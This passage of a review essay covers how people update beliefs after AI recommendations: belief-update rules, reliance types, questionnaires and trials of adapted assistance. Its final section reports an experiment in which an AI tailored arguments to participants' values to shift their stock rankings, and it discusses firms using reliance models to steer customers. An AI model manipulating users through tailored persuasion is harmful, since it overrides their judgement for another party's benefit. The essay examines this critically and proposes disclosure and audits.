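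Under the inertial rule, the participant moves towards the nearest belief that is consistent with the recommendation. "More likely Over 21" is consistent with any probability from 50% upwards, so for a participant who starts at 10%, the nearest is 50%. The pooled estimate is that people move 56% of the way there, which takes the participant to 0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 50%, or 32.4%. If the first belief had already been above 50%, it would not have changed.

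The subjective version of the inertial rule lets people read more into the recommendation. Someone might take "more likely" to mean at least 68%, which is the pooled estimate for "Over 21". Moving 41% of the way from 10% to 68% gives 34%.

All the rules except the quasi-Bayesian one give nearly the same answer here, but they differ more for other first beliefs. The table shows their predictions after "More likely Over 21", using the pooled estimates. The last column gives the approximate averages for participants whose first beliefs were at most 10%, between 40% and 50%, and at least 90%.

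| First belief | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial | Subjective inertial | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10% | 27% | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 54% | 53% |
| 95% | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The quasi-Bayesian rule predicts small changes to extreme beliefs and large changes to those in the middle, the opposite of what people did. It predicts no change to a belief of exactly 0%. Some people who report 0% may not mean it literally, but the rule still came last when Kovach and colleagues allowed for this. The contraction rule's fault is that it predicts someone who is 95% sure will become less sure when the AI agrees with them.

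### The rule that loses overall but fits the most people

To compare the rules, Kovach and colleagues pooled all 60,252 pairs of beliefs and split them at random 100 times. Each time, they fitted the rules to 70% of the pairs and predicted the rest. The quasi-Bayesian rule had a larger average squared error than both the contraction and inertial rules in every split. Of these three, the inertial rule had the smallest error in 76% of splits and the contraction rule in 24%. When they added the subjective inertial rule, it had the smallest error in every split.

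The inertial rule did this well with a single parameter, whereas the quasi-Bayesian rule has three and the contraction rule four. It also fitted artificial patterns of updating much worse than the other rules did, so its success with real people doesn't come from being flexible enough to fit anything.

Kovach and colleagues then fitted the rules to each participant separately. In the same three-rule comparison, the quasi-Bayesian rule was now the best fit for the largest group of participants.

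| Rule | Best for, three rules | Best for, four rules | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Bayesian | 37.7% | 32.1% | 0.0256 | 0.0119 |
| Contraction | 34.5% | 13.0% | 0.0159 | 0.0105 |
| Inertial | 27.9% | 22.5% | 0.0221 | 0.0134 |
| Subjective inertial | – | 32.4% | 0.0158 | 0.0098 |

The contraction and inertial rules make similar predictions when the AI contradicts somebody, and together they fitted 62% of people best. Because that majority was split between two rules, the quasi-Bayesian rule fitted more people best than either of them, though still only a minority. This partly explains the reversal.

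Another reason, shown in the error columns, is that the quasi-Bayesian rule fits many people well and a few very badly, so its median error is lower than the simple inertial rule's but its average error is higher. Those few people can decide the result in the pooled data, but they have no extra weight in a count of people. The quasi-Bayesian rule also has three parameters that can be fitted to each person, while the simple inertial rule has only one.

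The simple inertial rule also has a weakness that doesn't show in the pooled scores. Unless people ignore their first belief completely, the rule moves them only part of the way to 50%, so the advice would never change a yes-or-no answer. But participants' answers did become more accurate, so some of them must have crossed 50%. The subjective version allows this because its threshold can be above 50%.

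Neither version explains how often people kept their first belief. Participants' first beliefs agreed with the AI in about 62.5% of cases, and the simple rule predicts that they would change their belief in nearly all the others. Even allowing for the 32 people who never changed, it predicts no change in about 66% of cases, compared with the observed 78.6%. Kovach and colleagues consider the observed figure compatible with the rule because it lies between 55.7% and 85%, limits they calculate from the accuracy of people and the AI. But those limits cover every possible level of agreement above chance, and at the actual level the rule predicts clearly too few unchanged beliefs.

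The subjective version doesn't close the gap, because its higher threshold predicts at least as many changes. Most participants (80.1%) changed their belief sometimes, but less than half the time. Perhaps the same person dismisses some contradictory advice and moves towards the rest. A single inertial rule for each person can't represent that, but a model with a separate type for each decision could.

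### A mixture of two rules

Kovach and colleagues also fitted a mixture of two types, following the approach of Bruhin and colleagues. They estimate that 32.5% of people (95% interval: 27.2% to 38.2%) are quasi-Bayesian and 67.5% follow the subjective inertial rule. The plan they registered before collecting the data did not include this analysis.

People of the same type follow the same rule here, but each person has their own parameters. Someone who moves almost all the way to the threshold and someone who barely moves can both belong to the inertial type. The share of people in each type therefore doesn't show how much people rely on the AI.

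The mixture compares the two rules through each person's average squared error on held-out decisions. Its formula implies:

odds for inertial over quasi-Bayesian = (quasi-Bayesian error / inertial error)^80

The exponent is half the number of photographs, and the odds are calculated before weighting by the types' shares. If the quasi-Bayesian error is 1% larger, the odds are about 2 to 1. If it is 10% larger, they are about 2,000 to 1, so a small difference in fit can produce near certainty about a person's type.

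One photograph can produce such odds. Suppose the inertial rule has an average squared error of 0.01 for somebody, which is close to the median. Over 160 photographs, its squared errors add up to 1.6. If the quasi-Bayesian rule misses one belief by 40 percentage points that the inertial rule predicts exactly, and the two rules do equally well on the rest, the quasi-Bayesian rule's total is 0.16, or 10%, higher. The formula then gives odds of 2,000 to 1 in favour of the inertial rule.

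The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are independent between photographs. Real changes of belief look different, because many are exactly zero and some are large. A formula that gave less weight to large errors, or included a separate probability of no change, would produce less extreme odds.

Many participants also gave little evidence of their type. About a third changed their belief on at most eight of the 160 photographs. For the 32 who never changed it, both rules can fit perfectly by giving the recommendation no weight. If the fits tie exactly, these people don't affect the estimated shares. But if tiny numerical differences break the tie, the formula can give one type a probability close to 1. It treats average errors below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to missing by a thousandth of a percentage point. If one rule had this error and the other had twice as much,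 the odds would favour the first by about 10²⁴ to 1.

This could affect the shares. The quasi-Bayesian share among the remaining 345 people would be about 36% if the formula put all 32 in the inertial type, and about 26% if it put them all in the quasi-Bayesian type. Reporting people who never update as a separate group would be clearer.

The mixture also leaves out the contraction rule, even though that rule's average error for individuals was almost the same as the subjective inertial rule's. People who follow the contraction rule are therefore assigned to one of the two types, and many probably count as inertial. The inertial rule differs from contraction in having thresholds beyond which people stop updating. In a separate test, only 46.7% of participants showed clear thresholds for both recommendations, though the test may have missed some people. The evidence that about two-thirds of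 people are not quasi-Bayesian is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are all inertial.

### Accuracy information and confidence

About half the participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time and how often it was right for people over and under 21. The estimated quasi-Bayesian share was 34.9% in this group and 30.0% in the group without the information (p = 0.41). The interval for the whole sample implies a margin of error of about 11 points on this difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 10 points.

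The accuracy information also added little to what people had already guessed. When asked afterwards how often the AI was right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group 67%. Such information might have a larger effect on people who start with badly mistaken beliefs about the AI.

People's beliefs about the AI and about themselves predicted how far they moved when it contradicted them. Kovach and colleagues used the subjective inertial rule to estimate each participant's AI weight, the fraction of the distance to the threshold that the person moved when the AI contradicted them. The average was 34%. People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher had weights 3.4 points higher on average, while those who were 10 points more confident in their own first beliefs had weights 2.8 points lower. Neither measure clearly predicted where a person's thresholds were.

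Participants answered the survey after the task, so their behaviour in the task could have influenced their answers. Someone who had often moved towards the AI's advice might conclude that it must have been accurate. Asking the same questions before the first photograph would help to show whether people's views of the AI shaped their behaviour or the reverse.

### Comparing the two studies

Both studies suggest that people combine the AI's advice with their own judgement, and that they differ in how strongly they respond to it. The age experiment gives better evidence of individual differences, because the researchers fitted rules to each person separately and tested them on that person's other decisions, whereas the Mix and Match analysis doesn't track who made each decision.

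The studies' findings about confident people are compatible, because a large change in belief need not change the decision. In the Mix and Match model, people are less likely to accept advice that contradicts them when they are more confident. In the age experiment, people with the most extreme beliefs moved furthest. The average person who started at 2.5% ended at 32% and would still answer "under 21". The average person who started at 45% moved only about 8 points, but that was enough to change the answer to "over 21".

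The types in Mix and Match are hard to match up with those in the age experiment, even though both studies seem to find a minority of about a quarter to a third and a larger majority. The shares are of decisions in Mix and Match and of people in the age experiment. The Mix and Match types also use the same formula with different parameters, while the types in the age experiment use different formulas. Finally, steepness in Mix and Match describes how acceptance responds to a combined confidence that includes the AI's, and the AI in the age experiment gave no confidence score.

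If the age experiment had recorded only final yes-or-no answers, its two types would have been hard to tell apart. Someone might think a person is under 21 and then see "More likely Over 21". With the pooled estimates, the quasi-Bayesian rule changes their answer if they were less than 70% confident, and the subjective inertial rule changes it if they were less than 63% confident. Both behave like the confidence-threshold rule that Mahmood and colleagues used. Two inertial people with different AI weights could differ more in their answers than an inertial person and a quasi-Bayesian one.

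An experiment could connect the two sets of types by showing people the AI's confidence and recording both their beliefs and their final decisions. Researchers could then fit both mixtures to the same people and check whether those with steep acceptance curves tend to follow a particular belief rule.

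## Recognising a person's type and adapting the assistance

A designer could use fitted types to give Ana, Ben and Carla different help. The system would have to estimate each new user's type, either from a questionnaire before the first decision or from the decisions themselves. Questionnaires have so far been poor predictors of how people use advice, and it is hard to tell from trials of adapted assistance whether adapting to the person made a difference.

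### Predicting a type before the first decision

Before their drone experiment, Chung and Yang gave the 130 participants a survey that measured 28 characteristics. Average scores on seven of them differed significantly between the three trust clusters. Disbelievers were more neurotic and scored lower on two scales that measured their expectations of automation. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (wide interests and imagination) and "masculinity", which here means belief in separate roles for men and women.

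The published test statistics imply that cluster membership accounts for only 5% to 7% of the variation in each score. For example, disbelievers averaged 3.09 out of 5 on neuroticism and Bayesian decision makers averaged 2.67, but a randomly chosen disbeliever would score higher than a randomly chosen Bayesian decision maker only about 65% of the time.

With 28 tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance. Seven were significant, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The smallest p value was 0.008, so none of the seven would pass a threshold corrected for 28 tests (p below about 0.002).

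Chung and Yang also built a decision tree to predict a person's cluster from the seven scores, and report an accuracy of 70.0%. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would be equally accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants were in that cluster. The tree correctly classified 88% of disbelievers and 100% of oscillators, all of whom the single label would miss. But since its overall accuracy was only 70%, it must have misclassified many Bayesian decision makers. In the whole sample, about half of its disbeliever and oscillator labels would be wrong.

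Even these figures are probably too optimistic. Chung and Yang describe a test on 20% of the sample, or 26 people, but no whole number out of 26 gives 70.0%. All three percentages fit the full sample (91 of 130, 22 of 25 and 14 of 14), which suggests that the test included the people whose data was used to build the tree. Chung and Yang also used everyone's data to choose the seven characteristics.

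Cognitive style is quicker to measure. In their diabetes experiment, Li and colleagues gave 202 people three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. They classed people who got all three right as reflective, those who got none right as intuitive, and the rest as moderately reflective. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately, it seemed to influence reflective people more than the other two groups (p < 0.05).

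This difference may partly reflect skill. Li and colleagues estimated each person's unaided judgement from 53 other people who worked without AI. A reflective person who is better than the average member of that group at recognising diabetes will agree more often with an AI that is right 87% of the time, and the model will attribute the extra agreement to the AI's influence.

The participants who answered before seeing the advice provide a cleaner test. When the AI agreed with their first answer, it again had more effect on reflective people. When it disagreed, which is when we can observe reliance, the three groups did not differ significantly. But each form of assistance had only about 50 participants, or about 17 per style if the styles were equally common, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Scores on the seven-question reflection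 test in Chung and Yang's survey did not differ significantly between the trust clusters either.

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asking 810 participants how they usually make decisions and having them distinguish food facts from myths. People who tended more towards "buckpassing", or leaving decisions to others, asked for the AI's suggestions more, relied on them more and spent less time reading its explanations. More vigilant people, who like to gather information thoroughly before deciding, spent longer on the explanations.

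These are plausible signs of Ana's strategy and Carla's, but they are correlations along a continuum, and with 810 people a correlation of only 0.07 would be statistically significant. Even with a correlation of 0.2, if we used buckpassing scores to guess whether each person was in the more reliant or the less reliant half of the group, we would be right only about 56% of the time. For the radiologists discussed earlier, experience, specialisation and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

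### Types based on questionnaires

Some researchers find types in the questionnaire answers themselves. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues asked 1,426 people in China and the United States to rate 22 statements, such as "The AI is reliable" and "AI is my close friend". The statements measure emotional trust, trust in the AI's competence, belief in its good intentions, and perceived risk. The researchers then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the four scores and chose six profiles.

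| Profile | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on all four scores |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling trust in competence, little trust otherwise |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | Trust its competence and intentions, but feel no closeness |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, high perceived risk |
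| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, but high perceived risk |

The low-risk trusters, moderate trusters and full-spectrum distrusters make up 83% of people and differ mainly in how much they trust AI overall, so these three profiles could be slices of a continuum. BIC also kept falling beyond six profiles, from 32,484 for seven to 32,291 for eight, which can happen when a mixture approximates a smooth spread. Sun and colleagues stopped at six because another test did not support a seventh (p = 0.057) and six were easier to interpret. But they found similar profiles in an earlier sample of 1,546 people, so the patterns of answers seem repeatable.

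The profiles describe attitudes. People with higher trust scores reported using generative AI more often (a correlation of 0.44), but nobody in the survey had to accept or reject a recommendation. A rational truster might follow nearly all of an AI's advice, or might check it carefully because checking takes little effort. To find out which, researchers could give people the questionnaire before a series of disagreement trials.

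Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, comes closer to measuring behaviour by asking 382 students how they use large language models (LLMs) in their writing. The survey's twenty statements form four scales, one for each type of user. Strategic users have a clear purpose and check the output, instrumental users give the AI limited tasks such as rephrasing sentences, dialogic users develop ideas with it over several exchanges, and dependent users hand over the work with little checking. Hossain assigned each student to the type with the highest average score, which classified 34.3% as strategic, 30.9% as instrumental, 30.4% as dialogic and 4.5% as dependent.

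Unlike a mixture model, this procedure gives everybody exactly one type, however close their top two scores are. It also can't show how many types there are, because the researcher chose four in advance. The instrumental and dialogic scales are particularly hard to separate. Their scores correlate at 0.77, and a factor analysis put the items from both on a single factor. The published reliabilities imply that more than half the variation in the gap between a student's two scores is measurement error. If the students answered again with the same habits, only about two-thirds would score higher on the same scale as before.

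The labels can also hide a large difference in behaviour. About 13% of the 361 students who answered an open question said they refuse to use AI on principle, but the scales placed them among the strategic users. Someone who ignores the AI, like Ben, can therefore get the same label as someone who uses it and checks its output.

Students with more knowledge of AI were much less likely to be dependent users. With each extra point of AI literacy on a seven-point scale, the odds of being dependent rather than strategic were 89% lower. However, only 17 students were dependent, and the two measures overlap. One literacy statement is about being able to detect errors in AI-generated content, and a strategic-use statement is about verifying facts in it, so part of the relationship may come from students describing the same habit twice. Hossain recommends the scale for research and for planning teaching,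 not for grading students or detecting misconduct.

### When adapting is worth the risk

Suppose a designer is considering hiding the AI's recommendation until the user has given a first answer. In an invented example, this raises the accuracy of high-reliance people by 5 percentage points because they stop accepting bad advice, but lowers the accuracy of low-reliance people by 10 points because they now ignore even more good advice. If p is the probability that a user is the high-reliance type, G is the gain from adapting correctly and L is the loss from adapting by mistake, the designer should adapt when:

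p × G > (1 − p) × L

This means p must exceed L / (G + L), which is 10/15, or 0.67, in this example. At p = 0.5, the expected gain is 2.5 points and the expected loss is 5, so the designer should keep the standard display. At p = 0.81, the expected gain is about 4.1 points and the expected loss is 1.9, so adapting is worthwhile.

The earlier two-type model gave a probability of 0.81 for a newcomer who switched to the AI's answer on a single disagreement trial. A questionnaire that raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.56 would not justify the change. When the types differ as much as they do in that model, one relevant decision is more informative than a weakly predictive questionnaire.

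We can also calculate how much waiting for more evidence would improve accuracy. With that model's switch rates (83% and 20%) and nearly equal shares of the two types, hiding the recommendation from everybody would lower average accuracy by 2.4 points. Hiding it only from people who switch on their first disagreement trial would raise the average by 1.1 points. Waiting for three disagreement trials and hiding it from people who switched on at least two would raise the average by 1.8 points. Knowing everyone's type perfectly would raise it by 2.5 points.

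These gains apply only to decisions made after the system has classified the person. It may take about nine cases to get three disagreement trials, so waiting for them makes sense only for someone who will make many more decisions. The system could instead adapt after one disagreement trial and reconsider later. But people may switch less often once it hides recommendations, so it would need switch rates estimated under the new display to keep classifying them correctly.

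The values of G and L have to come from an experiment, because designers can't tell from a type's name what would help its members. Chung and Yang's disbelievers checked the photographs on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers' total score was 119 points lower out of a possible 1,500, mainly because checking took time away from the tracking task, and their threat detection scores were not statistically significantly better. Checking less might suit disbelievers under the experiment's points system, but it could be disastrous in a real surveillance task where a missed threat does far more harm than poor tracking.

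### Trials of adapted assistance

Recognising types is useful only if different types do best with different assistance. If showing an explanation works best for Ana, Ben and Carla, the designer can show it to everyone. To be worthwhile, adapted assistance therefore has to outperform the best single policy, not just the standard display.

The image-classification experiment by Mahmood and colleagues shows how much a better single policy can achieve. Users were 7 percentage points more accurate with an AI trained to concentrate on images that people find difficult than with a standard one. Most of the gain came from photographs of dog breeds, which people working alone classified correctly only 46% of the time. On these photographs, users' accuracy was 64% with the new AI and 55% with the standard one. On easy objects such as churches and golf balls, the new AI was much less accurate than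 the standard one (63% against 86%), but its users still did slightly better (86% against 82%).

Everyone in the treatment group had the same AI, and the researchers trained it on average human confidence. The trial therefore did not test adaptation to individuals, but its results suggest who might need a different AI. Mahmood and colleagues prove that, when people use a confidence threshold, the best weight for a training case is the probability that the person will adopt the AI's answer on it:

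weight = 1 − F(C)

Here C is the person's confidence in their own answer, and F(C) is the probability that their threshold is below C. Ana always adopts the AI's answer, so every case should have the same weight, as it did when the standard AI was trained. Her accuracy would match the AI's, which is 73% for the standard AI and 67% for the new one. Giving her the standard AI would raise her accuracy by 6 points, but giving it to a typical participant by mistake would lower theirs by 7. By the rule above, the system should switch to the standard AI only if the probability that somebody is like Ana exceeds 7/13, or about 54%.

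The researchers' simulations also support this. An AI trained for the wrong distribution of thresholds usually still improved the results, but not reliably when the true thresholds were mostly very high or very low, as they would be in a population of Anas and Bens. However, the simulations drew a new threshold for each decision, so they did not model people with fixed types.

Another trial adapted the explanation instead of the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes and reoffending with an AI's help. A language model wrote a short analysis of how each feature of the case might support the AI's recommendation. Showing people all the analyses, together or one by one, did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers then used earlier participants' decisions to model how each analysis affects people, and built a system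 that chose which to show. Users of this system were significantly more accurate than the comparison groups and relied less on wrong advice, even though they saw fewer analyses.

The behaviour model came from past users, and the best analysis to show also depends on the case. So the trial is good evidence for selecting explanations, but not for recognising a new user's type.

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct attempt to adapt assistance to the person. Participants chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. In the first study, 142 people received four kinds of support in random order, including explanations without a recommendation and advice only on request. The researchers used the data to learn policies, or rules for choosing which support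 to give in each situation. The policies accounted for the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone likes demanding thought.

The researchers tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people whose support followed a policy optimised for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people with any other kind of support tested, whether their need for cognition was high or low. The policies also achieved complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) publicised a journal version in August 2026 with a news release, *AI Recommendations*. The release describes a larger improvement than from any other type of AI support in use today, but the experiments can't establish this because they compared only a few alternatives on one task.

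Choosing the support for each situation beat the best fixed kind of support in these experiments, but the gain could have come mostly from adapting to the case rather than to the person. Withholding advice when the AI is uncertain, for example, might help everybody. To measure the benefit of adapting to the person, researchers would need to compare the full policy with one that uses the same information about the case but ignores need for cognition. They could also give some people the policy learned for the opposite group. If accuracy did not fall, adapting to the person would be adding little.

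Buçinca and colleagues also optimised policies for learning, which they measured with questions after the assisted task. People with low need for cognition learned more under these policies than under the accuracy policies, but only in the first experiment. People with high need for cognition did not benefit in either experiment. The researchers think that their learning measure gave a weak signal and that none of the four kinds of support reliably helps people learn.

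A questionnaire can sometimes predict useful details of behaviour. In their study, people with low need for cognition seldom asked for advice when it was available only on request. If a designer makes advice optional to reduce over-reliance, these people may therefore receive hardly any help.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that suggesting the best action at each step, without considering how the person will respond, can lead to worse results than giving no help. For instance, a driver might accept a navigation system's advice to join a motorway, then ignore its advice to leave at the next exit and end up further from the destination than on the usual route. The paper's method estimates how likely a user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do otherwise, then chooses suggestions accordingly. Dieckow and Murena tested it in a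 toy environment, so its value for real decisions is still unknown.

### Steering people with the same models

A behaviour model that predicts how somebody will respond to an explanation can be used to help them reject bad advice or to make them accept it. The system in *From Text to Trust* used its model to choose the explanations most likely to lead to a correct decision. A company could use the same model to choose the explanations most likely to make a customer buy its most profitable product.

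The explanations in that experiment were already one-sided, because the researchers asked the language model to justify whatever the AI had recommended. They did not treat its analyses as the AI's real reasons. Their system used these explanations to improve decisions, but the language model would produce equally fluent arguments for a wrong recommendation. Buckpassers might be especially easy to steer, since in the experiment by Mei and colleagues they relied on the AI more and spent less time reading its explanations.

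*Annie, Are You Okay?* reports an experiment on how far tailored arguments can sway people. The 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers had chosen the stocks so that several rankings were defensible, and assigned the AI one ranking to argue for. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. The recommendation and the evidence were the same for everyone.

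Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% (the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points). It also doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). But participants did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy or likeable, so a company that monitored only customer satisfaction would miss this kind of influence. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence.

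The experiment tailored arguments to people's circumstances rather than to their reliance strategies, so it doesn't show how much a model of reliance would add. The researchers also cite studies in which political messages tailored to a reader's demographic profile were no more persuasive than general ones. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can change decisions considerably without changing its recommendation or its evidence.

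Disclosure alone may not prevent this. The participants noticed that the AI had tailored its arguments and felt more influenced by it, yet the arguments still swayed them. In other research the paper cites, tailored messages worked better than general ones even when people knew about the tailoring. A notice such as "this advice is personalised" also leaves out what the system is trying to achieve. Telling people that the system earns a commission on one of the options would be more useful, because it gives them a reason to doubt the arguments.

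Asking for consent could give people more control if they can refuse to be classified and still receive ordinary advice. People who tend to leave decisions to others may also leave the default settings unchanged, so an opt-out could fail to protect those who are easiest to steer. An opt-in would protect them better, but some people who would benefit from adapted help would never receive it.

The paper on the stock experiment recommends showing users the AI's goals and how it uses their personal information, and measuring changes in their decisions as well as their opinions of the AI. An auditor could measure changes in decisions by giving a random group of users unadapted assistance and comparing their choices with those of users who get the adapted version. Adaptation is probably helping people if it makes them more accurate, but if it mainly moves them towards options that are more profitable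 for the provider, the system is steering them, however satisfied they are.
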